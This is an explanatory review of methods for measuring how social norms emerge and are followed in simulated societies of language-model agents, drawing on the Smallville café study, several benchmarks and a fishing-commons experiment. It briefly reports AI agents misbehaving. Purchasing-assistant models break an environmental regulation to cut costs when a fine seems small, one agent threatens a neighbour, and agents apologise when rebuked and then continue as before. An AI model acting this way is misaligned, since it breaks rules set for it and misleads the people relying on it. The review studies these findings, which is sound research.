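# Measuring norms in simulated societies of language-model agents and testing the results against human data

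## What is a norm in a simulated society, and what is there to measure?

In a simulated society of language-model agents, several software characters, each controlled by a large language model, share a world and interact over simulated hours or days. Researchers use these simulations to study whether a social norm, meaning a shared rule of behaviour, spreads through the group and whether the characters then follow it. The work combines long-standing research by philosophers and social scientists on how groups of people develop informal rules with decades of computer simulations of that process. The agents in those earlier simulations were much simpler, and most just chose whichever action brought the highest reward. Much of the vocabulary for measuring norms comes from those simulations.

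A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. A *generative agent* is a simulated character whose plans, speech and actions such a model writes, usually with a stored memory and a description of the character. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) built agents of this kind in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*. Each agent has a written description of its name, personality, occupation, short-term goal and relationships with the others. The model turns the agent's goals into a schedule for the day, with entries such as a light breakfast at half past ten, and then breaks each entry into smaller actions. The agents live in Smallville, a small virtual town from earlier work by Park and colleagues (2023), where they can see and talk to one another. The software puts what an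 agent sees into words, and the model writes the agent's thoughts about it. The software stores any rule of conduct that the agent picks up from these thoughts or from a conversation, and the model uses the stored rules when it writes the agent's next plan.

Language-model agents take in and produce text, so a norm can appear as a sentence in an agent's stored text, such as "no smoking indoors", or as a pattern in what the agents do. What is stored may not match what the agents do, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring norms.

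### What counts as a norm

A *social norm* is a standard of behaviour that members of a group share and maintain through their reactions to one another. In many places, for example, people do not smoke indoors, and anyone who lights up in a café can expect a stare or a request to stop. A behaviour can be common without being a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts shared rules of fairness with brushing one's teeth in the morning, which is very common but does not depend on whether one expects other people to do it. Belief alone does not make a rule a norm either, since people often endorse a rule and break it. The same entry describes a norm that almost nobody visibly followed. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972, hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share their prey. This behaviour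 makes sense if the sharing norm was still in force, but a count of shared meals would have missed it.

A *convention* is a shared choice among options that would serve equally well. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on. Once other drivers keep left, each driver has a reason to do the same for their own safety. Following a social norm often goes against a person's immediate interest, so people usually need some further reason to follow it.

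Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference precise. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. A player does best by defecting against a cooperator, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating against a defector. Defecting gives a better result whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get their third-best result. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation changes what the players want. Joint cooperation becomes the best result, joint defection the second best, and cheating a cooperator only the third. Each player now does best by matching the other, so joint cooperation and joint defection are both stable. Which one occurs depends on whether players expect enough others to follow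 the rule, and whether they expect enough others to think one should follow it. Some laboratory experiments on people measure both expectations directly, but a simulation that records only behaviour measures neither.

Researchers also distinguish a *descriptive norm*, which is what most people do in a situation, from an *injunctive norm*, which is what people think one ought to do. Ren and colleagues give shaking hands as an example of a descriptive norm and the rule against smoking indoors as an example of an injunctive one. They class tipping after a meal as descriptive, which fits diners who tip because everyone else does, but fits less well in a country where waiters get angry at people who don't tip. Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues define a descriptive norm more narrowly, as a rule that individuals follow when they expect others to follow it. Their starting example is the standing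 ovation, where people stand because those around them have. Toothbrushing is not a norm under this definition, because people would brush whether or not they expected others to.

Researchers in the field use the word "norm" loosely. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), a study of how a minority's behaviour takes hold in a larger population, uses "norm" and "convention" interchangeably. This is harmless within the study, but readers of a finding about "norm emergence" have to check whether the agents gave something up to follow the rule or only settled on a common label.

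### Five stages and what to count at each

Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, divide the older simulations into those with explicit norms and those with implicit norms. When norms are explicit, an agent stores a rule, reasons about it and decides whether to adopt it. When they are implicit, agents learn which action works, and an observer who sees most of them choosing the same action concludes that a norm has emerged. Morris-Martin and colleagues ask whether that conclusion is valid, since the agents have no concept of a norm and have only found the most popular or rewarding action. Simulations with generative agents can be of either type. The agents of Ren and colleagues store norms as sentences, while others play a repeated game and leave only a record of their choices.

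An explicit norm offers more stages to observe. The table follows one through an imaginary café.

| Stage | In the café | What researchers can count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone proposes the norm | One agent starts the day with the rule "no smoking indoors" | The agents that hold the norm at the start |
| The norm spreads | That agent asks a smoker to stop, and two others overhear | Conversations and thoughts that mention the norm |
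| Agents accept it | The smoker's store now contains the rule | *Acceptance*: the share of agents with the norm stored or stated as their own |
| Agents act on it | The smoker goes outside | *Compliance rate*: the share of agents, or of occasions on which the norm applied, where behaviour followed the norm |
| Agents react to breaches | A customer objects when a newcomer lights up | *Conflict count*: the number of recorded clashes between one agent's behaviour and another agent's norms; also reminders and penalties |

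Three other measurements apply to more than one of these stages. *Convergence time* is the number of interactions or rounds until a stated share of recent choices agree, so it describes the whole process. A *believability rating* is a person's judgement of how plausible or human-like an agent's behaviour looks, whether in a conversation or an action. An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores or labels what agents do. It can give believability ratings, and it can also count actions, for instance by marking each one as compliant or not.

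Acceptance and compliance need separate rows because an agent can accept a norm without complying with it. In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) divide acceptance into storing the norm and then deciding whether to adopt it. Some agents decide once and apply the norm on every later occasion, while others reconsider each time and so can accept a norm but later break it. Their 2019 survey suggests counting the agents that have adopted the norm, but the last stage of their 2020 framework counts agents that have adopted it and also comply.

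The gap between what agents say and what they do may be wider for language models than for older agents, because language models easily produce fluent agreement. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, point out that an agent may apologize and promise to change when rebuked, then carry on as before. They therefore want researchers to measure norms in agents' actions.

Compliance is evidence of a norm only if agents could have disobeyed. In some simulations they can't, because the software blocks the forbidden action or the programmer makes every agent obey, so compliance is perfect by design. Morris-Martin and colleagues also note that a norm may exist even if nobody punishes breaches of it, so the absence of reactions does not show that there is no norm.

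### When has a norm "emerged"?

Most researchers say that a norm has emerged once the share of the population following it reaches a threshold chosen in advance, but they disagree on the threshold. A 2011 review by Savarimuthu and Cranefield found thresholds from 35 to 100 per cent. In the later work that Morris-Martin and colleagues surveyed, the usual threshold was 90 per cent. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), which simulates agents living through an epidemic, also uses 90 per cent. Only a few studies require 100 per cent, and a small cluster of agents with a different habit can stop a population from reaching it. One study instead recognised a norm as soon as it had more followers than any rival.

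An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Ten agents eat at the same restaurant on five evenings. On the first evening, four leave a 15 per cent tip, three round up the bill and three leave nothing. On the next four evenings, the number who leave 15 per cent is seven, nine, eight and eight.

| Rule for "emerged" | First evening on which the tip qualifies | Does it still qualify on the fifth evening? |
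|---|---|---|
| More followers than any rival | First | Yes |
| 35 per cent | First | Yes |
| 80 per cent | Third | Yes |
| 90 per cent | Third | No |
| 100 per cent | Never | No |

The agents behave identically in every row, but depending on the rule, a researcher could report that the group converged at once, after three evenings, or never. If all ten agents have the tipping rule in their stores by the third evening, a researcher who counts acceptance could report a norm at 100 per cent while two diners still leave without tipping. Small populations make the problem worse. With ten agents, each diner moves the share by ten points, so a threshold of 91 per cent is in practice a threshold of 100.

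The dip on the fourth evening raises the question of how long a share must hold before it counts as a norm. Morris-Martin and colleagues found little or no discussion of this. Researchers generally declare that a norm has emerged as soon as the share reaches the threshold, because they assume that a norm will last once the agents have learned it. A group that switches back and forth between two customs could therefore pass the test for each in turn.

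Some behaviour varies on a continuous scale, so agents cannot be sorted into those who follow a norm and those who do not. *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms* (2023) calls a cut-off such as 80 per cent arbitrary and, for continuous traits, instead requires that differences across the population shrink and the average stop moving. In its simulation, the size of the bite that agents took met both conditions. The averages for agents' readiness to punish and the severity of their punishments also settled, but the spread between agents did not always narrow, so the case for a norm was weaker. For the ten diners, the equivalent would be to record the size of every tip and check whether the amounts become more similar.

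None of these criteria depends on why the agents behave alike. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, the share is 100 per cent, but the landscape is the cause. Anagnou and Salge take this example from research on animal norms and use it to argue for two conditions beyond regular behaviour. First, members' reactions must sustain the regularity, which requires that the agents can affect one another and that each acts as if it has something to gain or lose. Second, similar groups must be able to settle on a different behaviour. High-frequency trading meets only the first condition. Rival firms push one another to trade faster, and they cut the round trip for a signal between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 and then to 8.5, but the competition leads every such market towards the highest speed available. By contrast, a survey of sharecropping in more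 than 300 Indian villages found that almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but that the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

Anagnou and Salge turn their definition into three tests for a simulation. For the diners, a researcher would first check that tipping becomes more uniform. The researcher would then remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another, say by blocking all comments on tips, and see whether the habit collapses. (If it survives, it may still be a norm, provided that reactions upheld it earlier in the same group.) Finally, the researcher would restart the simulation many times. If some groups end up tipping and others do not, the regularity qualifies as a norm. If every group ends up tipping, something in the set-up or the model has probably fixed the result. Ren and colleagues saw the same norms emerge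 in all five of their runs and present this as their most significant finding, but by Anagnou and Salge's standard, that uniformity would be a reason to doubt that the regularities are norms.

Requiring a high share of followers can also mislead, because it would rule out real norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a norm does not usually need universal compliance, and that groups tolerate more deviance when a norm is new or seems unimportant. People also differ in how many followers they need to see before they conform. Since there is no natural threshold, a report that gives the share of followers at every point in the simulation is more useful than one that says only whether a norm exists.

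### Two reasons to run the simulation

Some researchers use the agents to predict how people will behave. A restaurant trade body might want to know what happens to tipping when card machines begin to suggest an amount, and simulating ten thousand diners costs less than a field trial. The simulation is useful for this purpose only to the extent that it matches human behaviour. The researcher needs a *human reference value*, which is a published result from experiments on people in a comparable situation. The researcher also needs to know that simulated diners respond to a change in conditions as real ones do. A simulated population that reaches 90 per cent in a way no human group would is a poor guide to the effect of the card machine.

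Others want to know about the AI agents themselves. Ren and colleagues, for example, write that generative agents will increasingly act as personal assistants, carry their users' differing preferences into shared situations, and run into the same social conflicts as their users. Researchers studying such agents need to know whether a result recurs with another model or with different wording in the instructions, and whether the agents tested have the same tools, goals and memory as the ones that companies use. A departure from human behaviour is a finding to report in this case, although it would invalidate a simulation of human diners. Researchers disagree about how far human data should still serve as a standard for AI agents.

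The same figure can therefore be well supported for one purpose and nearly useless for the other. A finding that nine in ten agents leave a tip might hold across every model on the market and still be unreliable as evidence about tipping in restaurants. It might also closely match tipping in restaurants because the model's training data contains so much about the practice, yet not help predict what the same agents would do about something people have never written about.

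## How are acceptance, compliance and conflict counted?

The smoking ban in the imaginary café is borrowed from a simulation that Ren and colleagues published in 2024. They put ten generative agents in Hobbs Café, a meeting place in Smallville, and tracked how many accepted the rule, how many followed it and how often agents clashed. This is an early result from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. It is still useful for learning how the three counts work, because the appendices outline the prompts, the written instructions the model received at each step.

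### The café and its customers

The researchers gave the agents opinions about smoking, noise and tipping that were bound to clash. Carlos Gomez, an Egyptian poet, likes to smoke while he talks to people and thinks speaking loudly is a personal freedom. Tamara Taylor is pregnant and dislikes both smoke and noise. Tom Gomez, a student, is too poor to tip and tries to talk others out of tipping. Three of the ten agents smoke, five speak loudly or defend the right to, and the group is evenly split over tipping.

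Three of the ten agents are campaigners, whom Ren and colleagues call norm entrepreneurs: a mayor, a community volunteer and a performer. They start with norms, and their instructions tell them to speak up when they see a breach. All three oppose smoking and noise indoors. The volunteer and the performer support tipping, while the mayor opposes it. The other seven start with no norms.

The researchers did five runs, each of which covered two simulated days, cost more than $500 and took about seven days of real time. By the end of the second day, every agent had accepted and followed "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public". Both norms had emerged on the first day, whereas "tipping after meals" took until the end of the second. More than 70 per cent of agents had accepted each of the three norms within a quarter of a day, but it took nearly three quarters of a day for that many to follow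 the smoking and quiet norms, and much longer for tipping. Conflicts rose sharply at first and then almost vanished.

### Acceptance

The software, called CRSEC after its four modules (Creation and Representation, Spreading, Evaluation, Compliance), stores each norm as a record with five fields: the norm's text, such as "no smoking indoors"; an importance score from 1 to 100; a label of descriptive or injunctive; and two flags that mark the norm as active and as valid. An agent has accepted a norm when its database contains the norm's record with both flags set to true, and acceptance is measured by counting these records.

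The model writes five opening norms for each campaigner from that campaigner's description. The prompt includes a sample record to show the format, a ban on smoking indoors with an importance score of 100. The campaigners' descriptions already oppose indoor smoking, so the model might well have written the same rule without the sample. All the runs used the sample, so they don't test whether it made a difference.

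To find a norm in an ordinary agent's conversations and thoughts, the model has to identify the conflict between the two parties, decide whether a norm is needed to prevent another conflict, and state that norm. The new norm is stored with both flags set to false. The model then checks that the norm matches the conversation or thought it came from, that the agent doesn't already have it, that its type is correct, and that it doesn't contradict a norm the agent has accepted. If the norm passes these checks, both flags change to true.

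None of these checks, as Ren and colleagues define them, uses the agent's description, so Carlos's fondness for smoking cannot directly stop him from accepting a ban on it. Only an accepted norm can block a new one, and Carlos starts with none. The mayor starts with five, and if one of them is a rule against tipping, the last check should reject a rule in favour of it. For the seven ordinary agents, then, accepting a rule is little more than hearing it and summarising it correctly. The figure of 70 per cent within a quarter of a day may mostly reflect how quickly news spreads among ten people in a café.

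Carlos's first morning shows how little resistance there is. At nine o'clock Tamara told him about the harm his smoke was doing, and he apologised and put out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he lit another, and the volunteer told him that the café strictly prohibited smoking. By 9:17 he had stored the ban as a norm of his own. Ren and colleagues present this as a seasoned smoker coming round to a rule against his own interest, but it took only 17 minutes and two conversations. On the second day he did go outside to smoke, and he reminded another smoker of the rule.

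The share of agents that accept a norm can also fall without any agent rejecting it. When the importance scores in an agent's store add up to more than 350, the model groups the norms by theme and merges each group into a more general norm, and the software deactivates the originals. Human evaluators noticed that the model scored most norms between 80 and 100, so four or five norms are usually enough to trigger a merge. In the example that the researchers give the model, a ban on taking photographs in public toilets and a call to be considerate become "Respect personal boundaries and comfort in public spaces." If the smoking ban is merged in this way, the share of agents that have accepted it falls, which is how Ren and colleagues explain the slight dips in their curves. Anyone counting acceptance has to decide whether an agent that holds the more general norm still accepts the original one.

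Merging may also explain why the norm "maintain a healthy environment" spread in all five runs, even though no campaigner began with it and no description mentions it as a preference. A ban on smoking generalises easily to such a rule.

### Compliance

In the café, the compliance rate is a share of agents and covers both plans and actions. The planning prompt contains an instruction to align the plan with the agent's accepted norms. When the model later breaks the plan into five-minute steps, the prompt lists the norms again, with an instruction to consider compliance with them.

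The software does not block forbidden actions, so agents can still disobey. But once "no smoking indoors" is in an agent's store, it is also in the instructions that produce the agent's behaviour. A high compliance rate therefore shows, at least in part, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed their prompts. This is useful to anyone who wants a software assistant to keep to house rules, but it is much weaker evidence that the other customers' reactions changed anyone's conduct. Anagnou and Salge describe designs like this one as a promising route to well-behaved AI, but say that researchers who use them are studying "the norms we put in". Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, likewise argue that agents with purpose-built norm components demonstrate norm-following and reveal less about whether norms arise on their own.

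The examples in the prompts have the same effect, since they include all three headline norms. The sample daily plan in the planning prompt has lunch followed by a tip, the action prompt features a character whose first norm is "No smoking indoors", and the prompt that checks for duplicates mentions using an indoor voice.

Ren and colleagues write that agents need time to comply with a norm after accepting it, and they see a parallel with human society. But the delay could also arise because the model wrote the day's plan before the agent accepted the norm. The researchers added the second reminder because plans can fall out of date in this way. The agent may also have had no opportunity to comply. An agent that accepts tipping at ten in the morning cannot tip until it has finished a meal, and there are only a few meals in two days. To separate a slow change of habit from a lack of opportunity,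 a researcher would have to record each agent's first chance to follow the norm after accepting it, and what the agent did then.

Opportunity may also better explain why tipping arrived late. The researchers suggest that breaches of descriptive norms cause milder conflicts, which makes the norm harder for agents to recognise. But their figures show that over 70 per cent of agents had accepted tipping within a quarter of a day, about as fast as they accepted the other two norms, so the delay was in acting on the norm rather than recognising it.

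Deciding who counts as compliant is also difficult. Seven of the ten agents don't smoke, so they would obey a smoking ban even if they had never heard of it. Ren and colleagues don't explain who or what judged each plan and action, whether a non-smoker drinking coffee counts as following the ban, or whether an agent that follows a norm once and then breaks it stays in the total. An invented day in the café shows how much these choices matter. Each of the three smokers wants a cigarette ten times while indoors. One goes outside every time, another eight times, and the third twice.

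| What the researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents that followed the ban at least once, non-smokers included | 10 of 10 (100 per cent) |
| Agents that never broke the ban | 8 of 10 (80 per cent) |
| Occasions on which a smoker wanted a cigarette and went outside | 20 of 30 (67 per cent) |
| Smokers that never broke the ban | 1 of 3 (33 per cent) |

A researcher could truthfully report 100 per cent compliance on a day when ten cigarettes were smoked inside the café. The rate per occasion is the most informative of the four measures because it leaves out people who were never tempted. But it gives the most weight to those who are tempted most often, so it is best to report it alongside the spread between agents.

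Another weakness of rates per agent is that they depend on how long the simulation lasts. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) reports the share of agents with at least one violation in simulations of 15 rounds. An agent with an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a norm in each round has a 54 per cent chance of at least one violation in 15 rounds and a 79 per cent chance in 30, although its behaviour is no worse. Unlike the café study, the paper states how it identifies a violation. A language model reads each agent's last three rounds and scores the latest as clean, uncertain or a clear violation, and only clear violations count. A stronger model agreed with these verdicts for 81 to 89 per cent of agents and found that the first model had flagged too few.

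Researchers can also build the temptation to break a norm into the test. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places an agent on a grid laid out as a café or a shop, with errands to run and a norm to observe. In every test episode, an agent that ignores the norm and takes the shortest route always breaks it, so no agent complies by accident. The software checks each move against a fixed rule, so no judge is needed. An agent counts as successful only if it also finishes its errands, because an agent that never moved would never break a rule about where to walk.

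### Conflicts

To detect a conflict, the café software gives the model an agent's accepted norms and a description of what that agent can see, and the model answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, a campaigner should start a conversation, while an ordinary agent may or may not, depending on how it is described.

Ren and colleagues point out that an agent with no norms can't detect a conflict, so at the start only the three campaigners can register one. The researchers don't explain how they produced the published conflict count, but if it is a tally of the yes answers, it depends on how many agents hold norms as well as on how the agents behave. Suppose Carlos smokes one cigarette an hour in front of the other nine agents. If three of them hold a norm against smoking, that makes three conflicts an hour. Once all nine accept the norm, it makes nine, even though Carlos smokes no more than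 before. The researchers attribute the early surge in conflicts to the agents' differing values, but some of it could come from the growing number of agents able to detect a conflict.

A low conflict count is just as ambiguous. There would be no conflicts among ten agents who all smoked and had never heard of a ban, or among ten agents who never met. Ren and colleagues say that their agents did not interact less once the norms were in place, which would rule out fewer meetings as the explanation for the decline in conflicts, but they don't report conflicts as a share of encounters.

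Tamara's complaint came at nine o'clock on the first morning, although she is an ordinary agent and began the day without norms. Either she had already picked one up, or she objected because her description says that she hates smoke. In the second case, the conflict detector would have had no norm to work with, and a tally of yes answers would miss what anyone watching would see as a social conflict.

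Models of that generation were also unreliable at spotting breaches. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 80 short stories about a family at home, using ten household norms, and compared their answers with the majority view of three human readers. ChatGPT-4 did best, and 86 per cent of its answers matched the majority view, but it missed 51 per cent of the violations that the readers saw. Its overall accuracy was still high because in most cases nobody had broken the norm, and it wrongly reported a violation in only 4 per cent of those.

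It was also more accurate on prohibitions (90 per cent) than on obligations (83 per cent). In the café, failing to tip is an omission, so it gives other agents little to observe, unlike smoking or shouting, which could help to explain why tipping caused so little visible friction. The error rates in the café may have been quite different, since its stories and norms were different, but without a check against human readers nobody knows what share of the clashes was counted.

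### How much do five runs show?

The norms emerged in all five of Ren and colleagues' runs. The paper says they "always" emerge, but five runs are too few to rule out a much less reliable process. If a norm has a probability *p* of emerging in any one run, the chance of five successes in a row is *p*⁵. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is usually the value of *p* that would produce a result this good only 2.5 per cent of the time. Solving *p*⁵ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.478, so the interval runs from about 48 to 100 per cent. That range includes the possibility that the café's smoking ban fails to take hold half the time.

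The interval narrows slowly as runs are added. Ten successes out of ten would raise its lower end to 69 per cent, and 20 out of 20 to 83 per cent. Raising it above 90 per cent would take 36 successes without a failure. Those runs would have cost more than $18,000 at the café's prices and taken about eight months if done one after another.

Agents in the same run talk to one another, and one persuasive mayor can affect all of them, so five runs with ten agents each provide fewer than 50 independent pieces of evidence. Muralidharan and colleagues account for this by treating each run as a cluster in their statistics, with ten runs for every combination of model and set-up. Ye and Steinhardt use eight runs per setting and report 95 per cent intervals.

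The interval also covers only random variation between runs of one design. All five café runs used the same ten characters, prompts and models, so they cannot show what would happen with six smokers or with a mayor who smoked. Repeating the same design cannot establish whether the agents' interaction produced the pattern at all.

### Better counts

A conflict count is much more useful with a denominator. The researcher fixes a list of norms before the simulation starts, has an outside observer apply it to everyone, and divides the number of breaches by the number of encounters in which a breach was possible. If 40 encounters in the morning produce 12 conflicts and ten in the evening produce three, the count falls by three quarters but the rate stays at 30 per cent. *Emergence World* (2026), a long-running simulation of towns of agents, gives a simpler denominator, the total number of actions.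 One of its agents committed no violations in 1,826 actions while living among copies of the same model. In a town that mixed different models, the same character threatened a neighbour who had twice burned down its home. The total overstates the opportunities for a breach, because most actions offer no chance to break a rule, but it at least shows readers how much behaviour the zero count is based on.

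The most serious gap in the café study is that Ren and colleagues report no run without the norm modules. They acknowledge that language models may already have learned social norms from their training text. GPT-4 might well have sent some smokers outside when a pregnant customer complained, even without a database of norms. We therefore don't know how much of the 100 per cent is due to CRSEC.

Agents without norm modules store no norms and can't register conflicts, so both counts would be zero by design. They can be compared with the full system only on their behaviour, as judged by an outside observer. It would be more informative to test an intermediate version in which agents collect norms as before, but the planning and action prompts leave those norms out. If compliance collapsed, it had depended on the reminders in those prompts; if it held up, the conversations themselves had changed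 what the agents did.

*Normative Modules* (2024) makes a similar comparison between an agent with a norm module and a baseline agent without one. The agents harvest fruit in a community that criticises those who pick the wrong kind. When the community favoured apples, the agent with the module picked at least 90 per cent apples in every condition, while the baseline agent often failed to settle on them. When the community rejected apples and five other agents enforced this, the agent with the module practically stopped picking them, but the baseline agent carried on despite the criticism. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) turns the approach into a general procedure in which researchers hold the simulated world fixed, write each candidate mechanism as a rule in plain language and estimate its effect from matched runs.

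Results from Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that measuring norms by having agents state them can change how the agents behave. In their simulation, 12 agents, divided into groups of four, repeatedly decide how much of a ten-unit allowance to put into a shared pot. One version has no social mechanisms. Another adds a private question after each round about what others typically give and what is acceptable to give, and later shows each agent its own answers. This addition raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 units, depending on the model. It was the only change that raised them in all four model families; discussion and choice of partners did not reliably do so. The researchers acknowledge that the question is an intervention as well as a measurement. CRSEC does something similar when it writes an agent's norms into the next plan.

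A researcher could also continue the simulation after the campaigners leave, because two days with the mayor present cannot show whether the customers would keep the café smoke-free without him. For CRSEC, though, removing the campaigners would be too easy a test. Except when it merges similar rules, the software never makes an agent drop an accepted norm, so Carlos's prompts would keep including the ban. A harder and more informative test would be to bring in new customers who smoke and have no stored norms. If the remaining agents object and the newcomers start going outside, the group is passing the norm on by itself. Acceptance and compliance need separate counts here too, because they may recover at different speeds. After Muralidharan and colleagues deliberately disrupted their groups, the agents' stated expectations recovered faster than their contributions.

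## How is compliance measured when the norm is unstated or costly to follow?

When the agent Carlos goes outside to smoke, the café's smoking ban is already in his prompt, and he loses no points or money by obeying it. Researchers learn more when the prompt omits the norm and the agent has to infer it from what others do, or when following the norm means giving something up.

Making a norm costly to follow does not always make the test hard. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. A state regulation required the assistant to buy from a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for toner cartridges, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt gave the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten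 of the twelve models complied every time.

Adding a weak penalty made some models less likely to comply. The prompt now mentioned a $2,400 fine, equal to what the company would save by breaking the rule, and said that an audit was unlikely to catch a violation. Compliance fell from 100 per cent to 34 for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 for Gemma 4, though five other models stayed at 100. When the prompt only reported that a regulation existed and mentioned the small fine, compliance fell to 9 per cent or below for every model if an employee had an urgent deadline. A compliance rate for a written rule therefore depends heavily on what else is in the prompt.

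### A norm that nobody states

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) leaves the norm out of the tested model's prompt. The model joins a simulated group chat with three or four other members, all played by Gemini 3 Flash, who follow a norm without stating it. In one chat, people answer simple factual questions in a single line. In another, friends respond to bad news with dark jokes, and sympathy seems out of place. The conversation gives the newcomer chances to break the norm. When it does, the others may tell it so, post an eye-roll emoji, mimic its wording or ignore it. The 14 norms form seven opposed pairs, such as brief answers against full ones, so no single style of writing suits every chat. Each of the six models tested took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

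The researchers measure the response to disapproval by a *repair rate*, which is how often the model apologises, retracts or switches to the group's style within three turns of a reaction. They measure adaptation to peers by correlating two quantities across the chats in which the model breaks the norm at least once. The first is how many times the others had visibly followed the norm before the model's first breach, and the second is the share of the model's later actions that were also breaches. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the model tended to break the norm less after its first breach if it had seen more examples beforehand.

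| Model | Repair rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Jacniacki and Bilski class the first two as frontier models and the other four as open-weight (anyone can download them). The frontier models' average repair rate is 82 per cent and the open-weight models' is 64 per cent, although Gemini leads Gemma by only eight points. The correlations for the four open-weight models are indistinguishable from zero. The open-weight models date from 2024 and 2025 and the frontier models from 2026, so the gap in repair rates may reflect age as much as any other difference.

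The repair rate counts an apology the same as a change in behaviour, and the scoring can be lenient about what counts as a change. In one of the published chats, Claude plays an engineer in a group that expects one-line answers. It answers a question in 15 words, and Gemini 3 Flash, which also does the scoring, labels this a breach. A colleague moves on to the next task, which counts as disapproval by silence. Claude's next message counts as a repair, although it is 20 words long. Repairs were more common after blunter signals, at 80 per cent after a direct rebuke and 61 per cent after mockery.

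The correlation is also hard to interpret. A model that always stopped after its first breach would have no later breaches in any chat, so it would show no correlation, just like a model that never stopped. A negative correlation could also arise without learning. If a model's usual style happens to suit a norm, its first breach will tend to come late, after many examples, and it will rarely breach the norm again. Some chats open with another member breaking the norm and getting a reaction, so comparing breach rates with and without that opening would be a cleaner test.

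Both measures are calculated only from chats in which the model breaches the norm, so they leave out chats in which it gets the norm right from the start. Claude's repair rate, for example, covers only 547 of its 1,000 chats. The opposed pairs partly make up for this omission. Across the six models, compliance was 99 per cent when the group used first names and 64 per cent when it used formal titles. A researcher who had tested only the informal groups would have reported near-perfect sensitivity to a norm that the models follow out of habit. Jacniacki and Bilski did not test people in the same chats, so none of these scores has a human reference value.

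### A rule that costs fish

A newcomer to one of these chats loses nothing by switching to shorter answers. Following the norm is more expensive in the fishing village that Gupta, Zhong and colleagues built for *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a paper at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems. Ten villagers share a lake. In each round they choose how hard to fish, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each has to eat a fixed amount. A villager whose reserves fall below zero starves. The fish that remain after the day's catch, *R*, then grow by

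*rR*(1 − *R*/*K*),

where *K* is the most the lake can hold and *r* is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, so the most the village can take in every round without running the stock down is *rK*/4. With *K* at 300, that is 15 fish a round in the scarce version (*r* = 0.2) and 45 in the rich one (*r* = 0.6).

The agents don't know the formula, but they see how hard the others fished and how well they are doing. They can monitor and fine one another, revise their own strategies, and propose and vote on a policy for the village. The winning policy goes into everyone's prompt for the next round, so the rule is explicit, but the agents wrote it themselves and it may require them to catch less today.

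The main experiment crosses the scarce and rich lakes with altruistic and selfish starting strategies. An altruistic villager might begin with "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one with "Take as much as you can before others do". The researchers also tried mixed villages. They measured survival as the number of rounds, up to 50, before the stock collapsed or the first villager starved. They also compared the catch with the largest sustainable catch and examined the wording of the rules. They do not report how often the agents punished one another, and their parameter list sets the cost of punishing at zero.

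In the scarce lake, villages run by the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when the villagers started out altruistic, while those run by smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting attitude. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 villages often reached the 50-round limit and outlasted those of all six other models, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o villages typically lasted about 30 rounds. Some altruistic villagers in the rich lake starved because they fished too little. Model choice accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival there, and starting attitude for 2 per cent. All seven models are now old, and each condition had only ten runs.

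Survival is an indirect measure of compliance, because a village can obey a bad rule. One DeepSeek-R1 village began with a policy of fishing at full effort. If everyone had followed it, compliance would have been perfect, but the lake might have been empty within a few rounds. The policy had changed to an effort of 0.6 by round 10, and to a range of 0.6 to 0.65 with penalties by round 50. A GPT-4o village lowered its policy more slowly, from 1.0 to 0.6 over 30 rounds. Since these rules contain numbers, a researcher could check each villager's effort against them, but Gupta and colleagues let the agents judge who has broken the rule.

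The vote itself seems to help. In a further experiment with three of the models, villages that could vote but not learn from their neighbours' results lasted 27 rounds on average. Those that could learn but not vote lasted under 18, and those that could do neither lasted 16. Part of the benefit may again come from having an instruction in the prompt.

Before running the language models, Gupta and colleagues tested their simulated lake with agents that followed simple numerical rules. They checked it against three findings on human cooperation: punishment sustains cooperation, which declines without it; the outcome depends on how severe the punishment is and how fast the resource regrows; and more and less altruistic groups survive for different lengths of time. The simulation had to reproduce only the direction of each effect, not match a human figure. When the researchers switched off punishment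 at round 15, for example, the fish ran out sooner.

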